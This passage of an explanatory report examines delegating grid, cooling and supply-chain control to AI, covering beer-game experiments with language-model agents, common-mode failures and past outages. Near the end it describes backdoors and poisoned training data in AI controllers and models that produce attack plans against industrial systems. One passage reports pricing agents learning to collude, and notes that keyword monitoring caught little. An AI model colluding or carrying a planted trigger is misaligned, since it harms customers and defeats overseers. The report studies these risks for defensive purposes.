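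Luo and colleagues ran a better test, alternating daily between their AI controller and the existing rule-based one so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's but are stronger evidence that a learned controller can improve on fixed automation.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google's system is still in use and credits it with cutting cooling energy by 40%. That figure dates from 2016, when the AI only gave advice. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites the figure, and cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve.

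Other companies now use similar controls. The data-centre company Equinix reports in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) saving 900 megawatt-hours a year at a site in Frankfurt, and is considering a wider rollout. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling, power distribution and other overheads for every 100 units its computers used. This is 83% less overhead than the industry average, but Google doesn't attribute the difference to AI control.

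Data center cooling is easier to control than a grid because temperatures usually change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, a mistake affects only one site, and the old rules can take over while the building is still within its limits. On a grid, a cascade can spread within seconds, so returning to the old rules after a bad switching action may be too late. Google's system shows that an AI can safely make routine adjustments for long periods within independently enforced limits, but not that it can handle a grid emergency.

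### What grid companies let AI do

American electricity companies still use AI mainly for forecasting and planning. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI helps them predict demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and the inability to audit them hold back wider use. One expert told Utility Dive that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

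Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT uses machine learning to advise its operators and is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to apply it to plans for new grid connections. According to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time.

In Europe, GridOptions also only makes recommendations. These examples cover only part of the industry and don't show how much control Chinese grid companies have given to AI.

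Progress in the United States has been slow. Jeremy Renshaw, who led AI work at the Electric Power Research Institute in 2021, told Behr that widespread adoption would take five to 15 years. He thought it "very optimistic" to expect AI to be ready within five years to make split-second decisions in emergencies. The institute still advises beginning with decision support where mistakes have minor consequences, according to EPRI Journal.

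### Who should make the final decision

NERC argues in a white paper on AI in real-time operations that human operators should make the final decision.

Choi and colleagues give a legal reason for the same arrangement: eGridGPT can't be held accountable. Operators also have to pass an exam and to document and justify their actions. In practice, having an operator review each action may also prevent some serious mistakes, because AI failed in some emergencies in the contests that people could probably have solved.

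The argument against requiring human approval is that it will become a bottleneck as AI takes on more work. This happened to Google's operators with the 2016 cooling system and to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, close to the 300 alarms a day that the process industry considers the most one operator can manage.

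Suppose a grid operator needs two minutes to check each action an AI proposes. At one proposal every five minutes, checking takes 40% of the operator's time. If a disturbance raises the rate to one per minute, the operator can check only half of them. The rest must wait, or the operator must approve them without a proper check. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took less than 90 seconds, which is less time than this operator would need to check one proposal.

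Yes-or-no questions, like those in Kroposki's example, speed up approval. An operator can approve a redispatch of generators with one keystroke, but still needs to know which generators would change, what would happen to the lines and whether the data is correct. Kroposki's list of future control room functions includes more automation, "especially in emergency condition".

The argument that human approval is a bottleneck is strongest for small, frequent adjustments that are easy to reverse, such as routine voltage control. For these, an operating envelope can replace approval of each action. PNNL (2024) describes a related approach, in which machine learning runs in local equipment to make decisions instantly. An AI controller in that equipment would have to do better than a well-chosen fixed rule.

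The argument is weaker for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as reconfiguring a major substation. A two-minute check does little harm if the grid can wait, and a wrong action could cut off power to a city. The hardest cases are emergencies that happen too fast for a person to review and are too unusual for engineers to have written a rule for them. AI control would be most valuable in these emergencies, but the contest programs were also least reliable in them.

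Grid companies could test whether human approval is worth the delay before they let an AI controller act without it. The AI would propose actions during normal operation, and operators would still make every decision. The company would record how long each review took, how often the delay made the action useless, and how many of the rejected actions caused harm when simulated. If few of them did and approvals often came too late, the company would have a good reason to let the AI act alone on that type of decision.

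## AI control of supply chains

A supply chain is the series of companies that make, store, transport and sell a product. Unlike a power grid, it has no central control room. Each company decides only what it will order, make or ship, and usually doesn't know how much stock the others have or what they plan to order.

Supply chains are also much slower than grids. Goods take days or weeks to arrive, so a manager normally has time to check an order that an AI proposes. But the manager also waits that long to learn whether the order was the right size, and will have placed several more by then. People handle this kind of delay badly, even when they have few variables to track.

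### The beer game

The best-known demonstration is the beer game, an MIT classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill as many orders as their stock allows, then decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain. The factory player decides how many to brew.

Deliveries take at least three weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

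*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal article 1989) analysed 11 supply chain games with 44 players, including MIT students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Demand did not otherwise change, but orders swung more widely the further up the chain they were placed.

| Who ordered | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders |
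|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the orders fluctuated. The teams' average cost was $2,028.

Sterman found that a simple formula described most players' decisions well:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × orders on the way)

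Here a is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the orders on the way that the player takes into account. On average, b was 0.34, so players ignored about two-thirds of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

Suppose a player expects to sell 8 cases and has a target of 28, with 4 cases in stock and 16 on the way. If the player counts everything on the way and orders half the shortfall (a = 0.5) on top of expected sales, the order is 8 + 0.5 × (28 − 4 − 16) = 12 cases. A player who ignores the cases on the way orders 20, and keeps ordering too much until the beer arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. One factory player who did this brewed up to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in stock, when the distributor wanted only about five a week.

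The players had written records of their orders, so they didn't lack the information. Most also misunderstood what had gone wrong. When Sterman asked them after the game to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe that demand had risen only once. They thought better forecasts would have helped, but a player with a perfect forecast can still reorder beer that is already on its way.

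Sterman's formula can also control the stock. With a and b both set to 1 and suitable targets, it ran the whole chain for $204, a tenth of what the teams spent. He chose those settings knowing the demand pattern, so a real company couldn't expect to save as much. But even when he simulated each player's own version of the formula, including the player's mistakes, the cost was about 5% lower than the player's, because the formula was consistent from week to week. Fixed automation could therefore handle much of what people do badly in the beer game.

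### The bullwhip effect

The growth of these swings along a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while orders to the company fluctuated widely.

Human error is only one cause of the swings in orders. Chen, Drezner and colleagues list several others in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Companies order in large batches, and they stock up during price promotions. When they expect a shortage, they order more than they need because they think the supplier will ration its customers in proportion to their orders. Forecasting also amplifies the swings, even if every company does it correctly.

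Suppose a retailer's deliveries take two weeks. The retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging the past five weeks of sales, and keeps enough stock in hand or on order to cover two weeks of forecast demand. One week, customers buy 10 cases more than usual. The retailer orders 10 extra cases to replace them. The extra sales also raise the five-week average by 2 cases and the two-week stock target by 4, so the retailer orders another 4, making 14 extra cases in all. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 4 fewer than usual.

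Each change in demand therefore appears in the orders twice, first multiplied by 1.4 and later by −0.4. If demand varies randomly from week to week, the variance of orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand. For a delivery time L and an average over p periods, the general result is:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula gives a minimum because a retailer that also holds safety stock based on recent forecast errors may amplify demand more. Chen and colleagues assume a company can return unwanted stock without charge, but their simulations suggest the assumption makes little difference.

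The next company up the chain sees only the retailer's orders and amplifies them again. After three stages, the variance of orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times that of customer demand. If all three companies can see what customers buy, they can base their forecasts on that instead. The formula then applies only once, with the total delivery time of six weeks as L, and gives about 6.3 times. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, the journal article behind this analysis, concludes that sharing information reduces the bullwhip effect but cannot eliminate it.

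The same formula shows how much other changes would help.

| Arrangement | Variance after three stages, compared with customer demand |
|---|---|
| Two-week delivery, five-week average | 9.5 times |
| The same, with customer demand shared | 6.3 times |
| One-week delivery, five-week average | 3.2 times |
| Two-week delivery, 20-week average | 1.8 times |

A drawback of the 20-week average is that it takes 20 weeks to adjust fully to a lasting change in demand. A retailer that never changed its target would reorder only what it had sold and cause no amplification, but it might often run out if demand rose permanently. When deliveries are slow, a retailer that adjusts its target to changes in demand will cause some amplification.

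An AI that replaced a careful manager but kept the same delivery times and forecasts would therefore produce the same swings. The AI could reduce them if it could distinguish lasting changes in demand from random ones sooner than an average does. Faster deliveries, which don't require AI, would also reduce them.

People add their own errors to this structural effect. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told players in a supply chain game how demand would vary and removed the usual operational causes, such as promotions and rationing, but the swings in orders still grew along the chain.

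### Language-model agents in the beer game

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) reported that language-model agents had learned to run the supply chain in the beer game by themselves and "overcame the bullwhip effect". Their fuller account, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), is more cautious.

A separate agent ran each of the four companies. The table shows the average total cost of a 20-week game. In some games, every agent could see current customer demand. In others, each agent had a budget it could not exceed.

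| Model | No help | Demand shared | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The Qwen model is a small one, which Long and colleagues call Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.

The human comparison group was student teams at Georgia Tech, whose average cost was 3,207. The paper's headline finding is that the best Qwen result was about 80% lower. But the human average covers only 11 teams, four of which did very badly. The median team spent 1,735, and seven of the 11 spent less than GPT-5 mini did without help. The best team spent 696, close to Qwen's best average. The Qwen agents therefore did clearly better than a typical student team, but GPT-5 mini needed help to do so.

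More information didn't always improve the agents' decisions, so a company can't assume that information useful to a manager will also help an agent. Current customer demand helped every model. A five-week history with an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Telling agents about stock levels and goods on the way often made the swings larger, even though the main mistake people make in this game is neglecting goods on the way.

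### Why identical games end differently

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand and instructions every time, and the costs varied widely.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
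| Qwen after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Language models generate their answers partly at random, so an agent may order different amounts in the same situation. The supply chain then amplifies the difference. If an agent orders 3 cases too many one week, it needs 3 fewer the next, so one random error disturbs the supplier twice. The supplier's agent reacts to both disturbances and adds errors of its own.

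Long and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show how the agents' random errors accumulate along the supply chain. Suppose each agent's errors have a variance of 1, and each company multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by 1.5. Each error disturbs orders twice, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2. The wholesaler's then have a variance of 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 5, the distributor's 9.5 and the factory's 16.25, even if customers buy the same amount every week. Similarly, in the experiments with customer demand fixed at four cases a week, the agents' orders varied from run to run, and varied most at the top of the chain.

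Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and taking the most common one didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents had no stable ordering policy, so a vote only repeated their mistakes.

Two other remedies worked. One was to train a shared model on thousands of simulated decisions, with feedback on costs from all four companies. The other was a fixed spending limit of twice total customer demand, which cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. This limit is a simple operating envelope, but in practice a company would have to set it without knowing future demand, and could set it too high to prevent much or too low for the agent to respond to a real surge.

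Training a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone made the supply chain perform worse than with no extra training. This is a problem for real supply chains, where independent companies may be unwilling to disclose their costs to one another.

### Agents compared with ordering formulas

Long and colleagues compared their agents only with people, although companies already have formulas for this job. The simplest is the base-stock rule, which *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) defines as follows:

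order = target − stock − orders on the way

The company subtracts the cases in stock and on the way from its target and orders the difference, or nothing if the result is negative. With a target of 20, 6 cases in stock and 9 on the way, it orders 5. The rule avoids the main human error, which is failing to count all the orders on the way. Some versions also cap the size of each order.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put three small language models in charge of a simulated four-company supply chain and compared them with two fixed rules. The first was a base-stock rule with a regularly updated forecast, and the second had each company order whatever its own customer had just ordered. Without a disruption, the second rule caused almost no amplification of swings in demand. The retailer's orders varied about 6 times as much as customer demand under the base-stock rule, and 7 to 18 times as much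 under the language models.

The agents filled at least 94% of customers' orders in every game, so customers hardly noticed a difference. But the supply chain as a whole earned less with agents than with the fixed rules in five of the six comparisons. Two of the three models often ordered nothing for several weeks and then placed a large order, although ordering in bulk saved no money.

These results are uncertain because Amar used only three demand patterns. When she repeated the same games with GPT-6 Luna, the variance at the top of the chain changed by a factor of up to 17. She also found that some calls to the models had failed, and that her software had treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. Seven of the failures came from a model that used its whole output limit on reasoning and never gave an answer. A company that used such agents would need a fallback rule for these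 cases, and the base-stock rule would be an obvious choice.

Language models should have an advantage when important information arrives in words, because a formula can't read a news report or a weather warning. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested this with a simulated chain that imported goods through a port. On day 11, a warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Customers bought an average of four units a day, so the importer stood to lose 12 units of supply. At a 50% chance, the expected loss was 6 units, and a simple rule would add that amount to the importer's target.

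The agents could read the warning but overreacted to it, ordering up to about four times as much extra stock as the simple rule would. Most also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which didn't receive goods directly from the port. The warning slightly lowered costs under the best formula but raised the average cost for all four language models, with a statistically significant increase for only two. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't measurably reduce the agents' costs.

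Agents do better when they manage a single company's stock, where no chain of other agents amplifies their errors. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports benchmark results for this simpler problem, where higher scores are better. A capped base-stock rule scored 0.44, GPT-5 Mini 0.46 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.49. Gemini achieved the highest of these scores, 0.54, when it revised the rule's recommendation. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) also found that a formula and a language model together did better than either alone, whether the model supplied the formula's inputs or adjusted its output.

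A company can also have a language model write an ordering program once, then use that program to place the orders. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* studies this approach. Staff can test the program at length before using it. Because the program doesn't call the language model for each order, it avoids the week-to-week randomness that caused trouble in the beer game.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or inexpensive, and more capable ones may place better orders. Long and colleagues found large improvements from one generation of models to the next.

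### What companies delegate now

Companies already automate ordinary restocking with fixed rules. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes base-stock rules and similar formulas as widely used, and Chen and colleagues worked with a large American retailer that set its stock targets at enough to cover a fixed number of weeks of forecast demand. The number of decisions makes some automation unavoidable. A supermarket company with 500 shops and 20,000 products in each has ten million stock levels to maintain, far more than its staff could review one by one.

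According to Long and colleagues, most companies use language models for single tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding what to restock, rather than to run a whole supply chain. In Duke Fuqua's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, Professor Song says that people's work is moving towards "supervision, exception handling, and judgment". She expects managers to investigate anomalies and decide whether to accept, change or overrule a recommendation.

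This division of work suits a supply chain better than a power grid, since a manager can often take an hour to review an unusual order without causing harm. It also keeps people in charge of cases like the typhoon warning, where the agents did worst. Deciding which orders count as unusual is difficult. A limit on order size would catch an agent that suddenly orders far too much, but not one that orders slightly too much every week for thousands of products.

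### When rival companies' agents react to each other

The four companies in the beer game share one goal, but real companies also compete. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) gives a simple example in which two agents set prices for competing firms. In the first round, one agent chose 40 and the other chose 70 to test the market. The firm charging 40 sold 60 units and the other sold none. This gave the agent that chose 70 a strong reason to cut its price, though one round isn't enough to tell where prices would settle.

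Prices set by AI systems might settle too high. Amar cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs trained by reinforcement learning learned to collude, and by Fish and colleagues, who found the same with language models. Customers would then pay more even if no manager had asked for collusion.

In Amar's experiment, the agents could post public messages, but none proposed a side deal involving money. This is only weak evidence that agents won't collude, because the game gave them no way to transfer money, the agents knew that the system recorded violations, and Amar searched the messages mainly by keyword.

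Competing buyers can also make a shortage worse. Joo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cui and colleagues with language-model buyers in a simulated drug supply chain. When the buyers received early alerts of a possible shortage, they more than doubled their stockpiling, while the total supply barely changed. Each buyer had a reason to order early, but the medicine it stockpiled left less for the others. Better forecasts for every company would not prevent this and might start the rush sooner. A supplier could prevent some of the stockpiling with a fixed rule that rations customers by their past purchases instead of their current orders.

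Communication between agents can help as well as harm. Joo and colleagues also cite research in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. Companies that allow this have to let agents share stock levels and forecasts while preventing them from agreeing on prices. Amar's system used software to block forbidden orders and a person to read suspicious messages. This is practical when four agents each send one short message a week, but much harder when thousands of suppliers have agents that negotiate all day.

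## Reliability: routine gains and rare failures

An importer whose AI orders too much stock can order less the following week, but a grid operator cannot correct a collapse this way. An AI controller could therefore make fewer mistakes than people do on ordinary days and still be more dangerous, if its rare mistakes are much larger.

### Independent and shared faults

Suppose a grid has 100 regions, each run by its own AI controller, and each controller fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one region fails every ten days on average, and three or more fail on the same day about once in 18 years. The chance that all 100 fail on a given day is 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

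Now suppose all 100 controllers are copies of one model with a flaw that shows up only in certain conditions. When those conditions occur everywhere at once, all 100 regions fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure.

| In 1,000 days | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regional failures | 100 | 100 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 95 | 1 |
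| Regions lost on a typical worst day | 2 | 100 |

The averages are equal, but a region that fails alone can import power and borrow repair crews from its neighbours. If every region fails at once, none can help the others, so each failure probably lasts longer and does more harm.

A comparison between AI and people can reverse if regional failures do more harm when they happen together. Suppose 100 regions run by people each fail independently on two days in 1,000, which makes 73 regional failures a year. AI halves that to about 37, but a shared flaw also shuts down all 100 regions once every ten years, which adds an average of ten failures a year. AI still has fewer failures, about 47 a year against 73. But if each regional failure in a total blackout does more than about 3.7 times the harm of an ordinary one, the regions run by people suffer less harm overall.

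A good operating record is weak evidence that controllers have no shared flaws. If the 100 controllers run for 1,000 days, they build up 100,000 days of experience, but a flaw that strikes all of them on the same day has had only 1,000 chances to do so. If no such failure occurs, engineers can be fairly confident only that such failures happen less often than about once every 333 days. Adding more copies of the controller would not improve this estimate. Engineers would need to run the controllers for longer or test them in more varied conditions.

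Delegation might still pay in purely financial terms. CSIS put the annual cost of congested transmission lines in the United States at more than $20 billion. If AI recovered a tenth of that, it would save $2 billion a year. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost of that blackout in the United States. Leaving inflation aside, the savings would cover one extra blackout of that size every two to five years. But nobody knows how often AI controllers would cause one. CSIS cites a survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations for any purpose, including forecasting demand.

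Most of the evidence on large failures therefore comes from older technology. The 2003 blackout, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the 2025 Amazon outage all began in fixed automation. They still matter for AI because AI controllers rely on the same kinds of servers, networks and software updates.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, the company whose alarm records were described earlier. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until it overflowed the software's memory.

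The rest of the energy management system kept collecting valid readings. But no alarm sounded, and the company had no separate alarm to warn that the alarm software had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that, without alarms, the operators still believed the grid was in good order.

When FirstEnergy's main server went down at 14:41, all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup went down 13 minutes later. With both servers out of service, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds.

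The computers had automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They didn't check with the operators, who didn't mention the missing alarms to them until 15:42.

By then, FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The lines were within their emergency limits, at 44%, 88% and 93%, when each touched a tree the company had let grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring company had telephoned at 14:32 to report that one of the lines had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

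The cascade began soon after 16:05. Within seven minutes it had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada, and 263 power plants shut down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy had time beforehand to prevent the blackout by disconnecting part of its own system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

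A simple rule that sent a test alarm every minute and turned on a light if it didn't arrive would have exposed the fault. An AI monitor might also have noticed the missing lines, since the raw data was available. But an AI monitor can stall too, and an operator who hears nothing from it can't tell whether it has stalled or the grid is running normally.

### The Amazon outage of 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, undid one another's work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

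DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Computers find it through the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses to use. AWS runs three copies of another program, the Enactor, in separate locations, so that if one fails, the others can still install the latest plan. The copies work independently, and that night two of them interfered with each other.

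1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, installed its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
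5. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region blank, and the leftover records prevented any Enactor from installing another plan.

Engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored all the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours. During the outage, the program that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to them. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many connections at once that they expired before it could finish, and it queued them all again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers experimented cautiously before limiting the incoming work and restarting the program in stages.

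Then a third automated system, which checks equipment and takes faulty units out of service, made things worse. It began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so it removed working equipment, put it back and removed it again. Engineers eventually switched off its automatic removals. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

AWS attributes none of this to AI, but AI agents would be prone to the same mistake because they also read the state of a system, decide what to do and act some time later. A language-model agent may take seconds or minutes to do this, and a second agent can change the system in the meantime. Checking the state again at the moment of action would prevent many such errors, but the agents' designers would have to build the check into the equipment rather than leave it to the agents.

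### The CrowdStrike update of 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs on Windows computers in many large organisations. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million devices, Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. Although under 1% of Windows machines were affected, the crashes halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after only 78 minutes, based on the times given in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

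CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small error. One type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch had been there since February but did no harm, because every earlier rule and every test accepted any value in the last field, so the software never looked for one. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

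Millions of machines had therefore carried the same flaw for five months without failing. This is the kind of shared fault described in the worked example, except that a new rule triggered it instead of unusual weather.

CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the company says the faulty rules were separate from them. Its engineers wrote the rules, and conventional software applied them.

Electricity companies could come to share an AI model in much the same way. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) expect large utilities to test several AI tools, while smaller ones often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. If several suppliers build their products on the same underlying model, utilities that chose different products could still be exposed to the same flaw.

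Human operators can also all make the same mistake when they follow the same procedure, as happened in Spain with the agreed procedure for stopping oscillations. But unlike 100 copies of a model, operators in 100 control rooms differ in experience and in what they notice.

### Conditions outside the training data

A learned model adds the danger that nobody has written down what it will do in a situation that has never occurred. A written rule doesn't have this danger in the same form, because an engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do.

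Suppose a model has learned from mild winters that demand rises by 300 megawatts for every degree below 10°C. The coldest day in its training data was −5°C. At −15°C, it predicts 7,500 megawatts of extra demand. But below −5°C, many heat pumps in this region switch to electric back-up heaters, so each further degree adds 800 megawatts. The true increase is 4,500 + 8,000 = 12,500 megawatts, which leaves the grid 5,000 megawatts short. A cold spell usually covers many regions, so every copy of the model would make this error on the same day.

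Sharma and Pursiainen argue that a controller facing new conditions may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or act erratically. Better AI can't remove the problem, they argue, because some crises have causes that nobody could have imagined beforehand. Their argument is conceptual and applies to every kind of controller. The Spanish emergency plan, for example, consisted of fixed rules, and its designers had not prepared for the kind of blackout that occurred. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also do worse in a crisis, since stress narrows their attention, but they think people are still better at interpreting a strange situation and finding a new way to look at it.

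The nearest case from a live system is Waymo's driverless taxis, which are controlled by AI. When a storm flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026, several of the cars got stuck. The reports don't establish whether the cars' training lacked floods of this kind. But one would expect several cars to have the same trouble in the same storm, because they all run the same driving software.

Some controllers can detect conditions unlike those they were trained on. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested rejected actions when its neural networks' predictions of the result differed too much. This check works if the predictions differ in new conditions, but the networks may all have learned the same wrong pattern. In the cold-spell example, several networks trained on the same mild winters could all predict 7,500 megawatts.

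### Whether large accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a combination of small faults confused the operators.

Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to correct mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators can see what has gone wrong. When a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them.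 Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

He also thought that safety measures could make matters worse, since every added device can interact with the others. AWS, for example, ran three Enactors to make its system more reliable, and the Amazon outage began when two of them collided.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations that seemed to avoid disasters despite being complex and tightly coupled: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, trained constantly, kept spare capacity and encouraged staff to report small errors. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most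 about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

That last practice answers one of Perrow's main arguments. He argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, that tightly coupled systems need central orders and strict obedience, and that no organisation could have both. The Berkeley researchers found organisations that switched between the two.

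Accident records can't easily settle the dispute. A system that has a disaster once every 50 years on average has a better than even chance of running for 30 years without one, so a clean record may be due to skill or to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-misses behind what looked like an excellent record, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

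The blackout of 2003 supports the Berkeley side. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces it to preventable failures by people and organisations, and remarks that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees, and its IT staff could have asked whether the alarms were working. One more test could have prevented the CrowdStrike crash too. The Amazon outage fits Perrow's view better, because each program followed its instructions and the failure came from an unlikely order of events.

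Perrow placed power grids among the tightly coupled systems whose interactions are fairly simple. AI control could make those interactions more complex. CSIS warns that adding complicated AI systems to an already complicated grid could create new kinds of failure, and that operators struggle to verify the output of tools they can't see inside. Faster controllers would also reduce slack if companies used them to run lines closer to their limits. The practices that the Berkeley researchers admired depend on staff who understand the system well enough to recognise a small error, and delegation may gradually erode that understanding.

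### Attacks

Accidents usually need an unlucky combination of events, but an attacker can create that combination deliberately. It is also a poor assumption that faults caused by attacks are independent, because an attacker who finds a way into one controller can try it on all the copies the same day.

AI controllers would give attackers new targets. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two methods of attack. An attacker can slip false examples into a model's training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor passes its tests and works normally until the trigger appears.

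In the attacks that officials reported in 2026, the attackers used AI against existing equipment. In August, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that targeted Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The advisory called the campaign "an active threat", as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the attackers had so far mainly been scouting and testing, and the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attacks.

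In October, the security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models produced attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. The models received information about their targets and did not have to carry out the plans. But Sabin points out that industrial equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack might disrupt it.

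On 5 December, the FBI said that attackers using AI had been targeting organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

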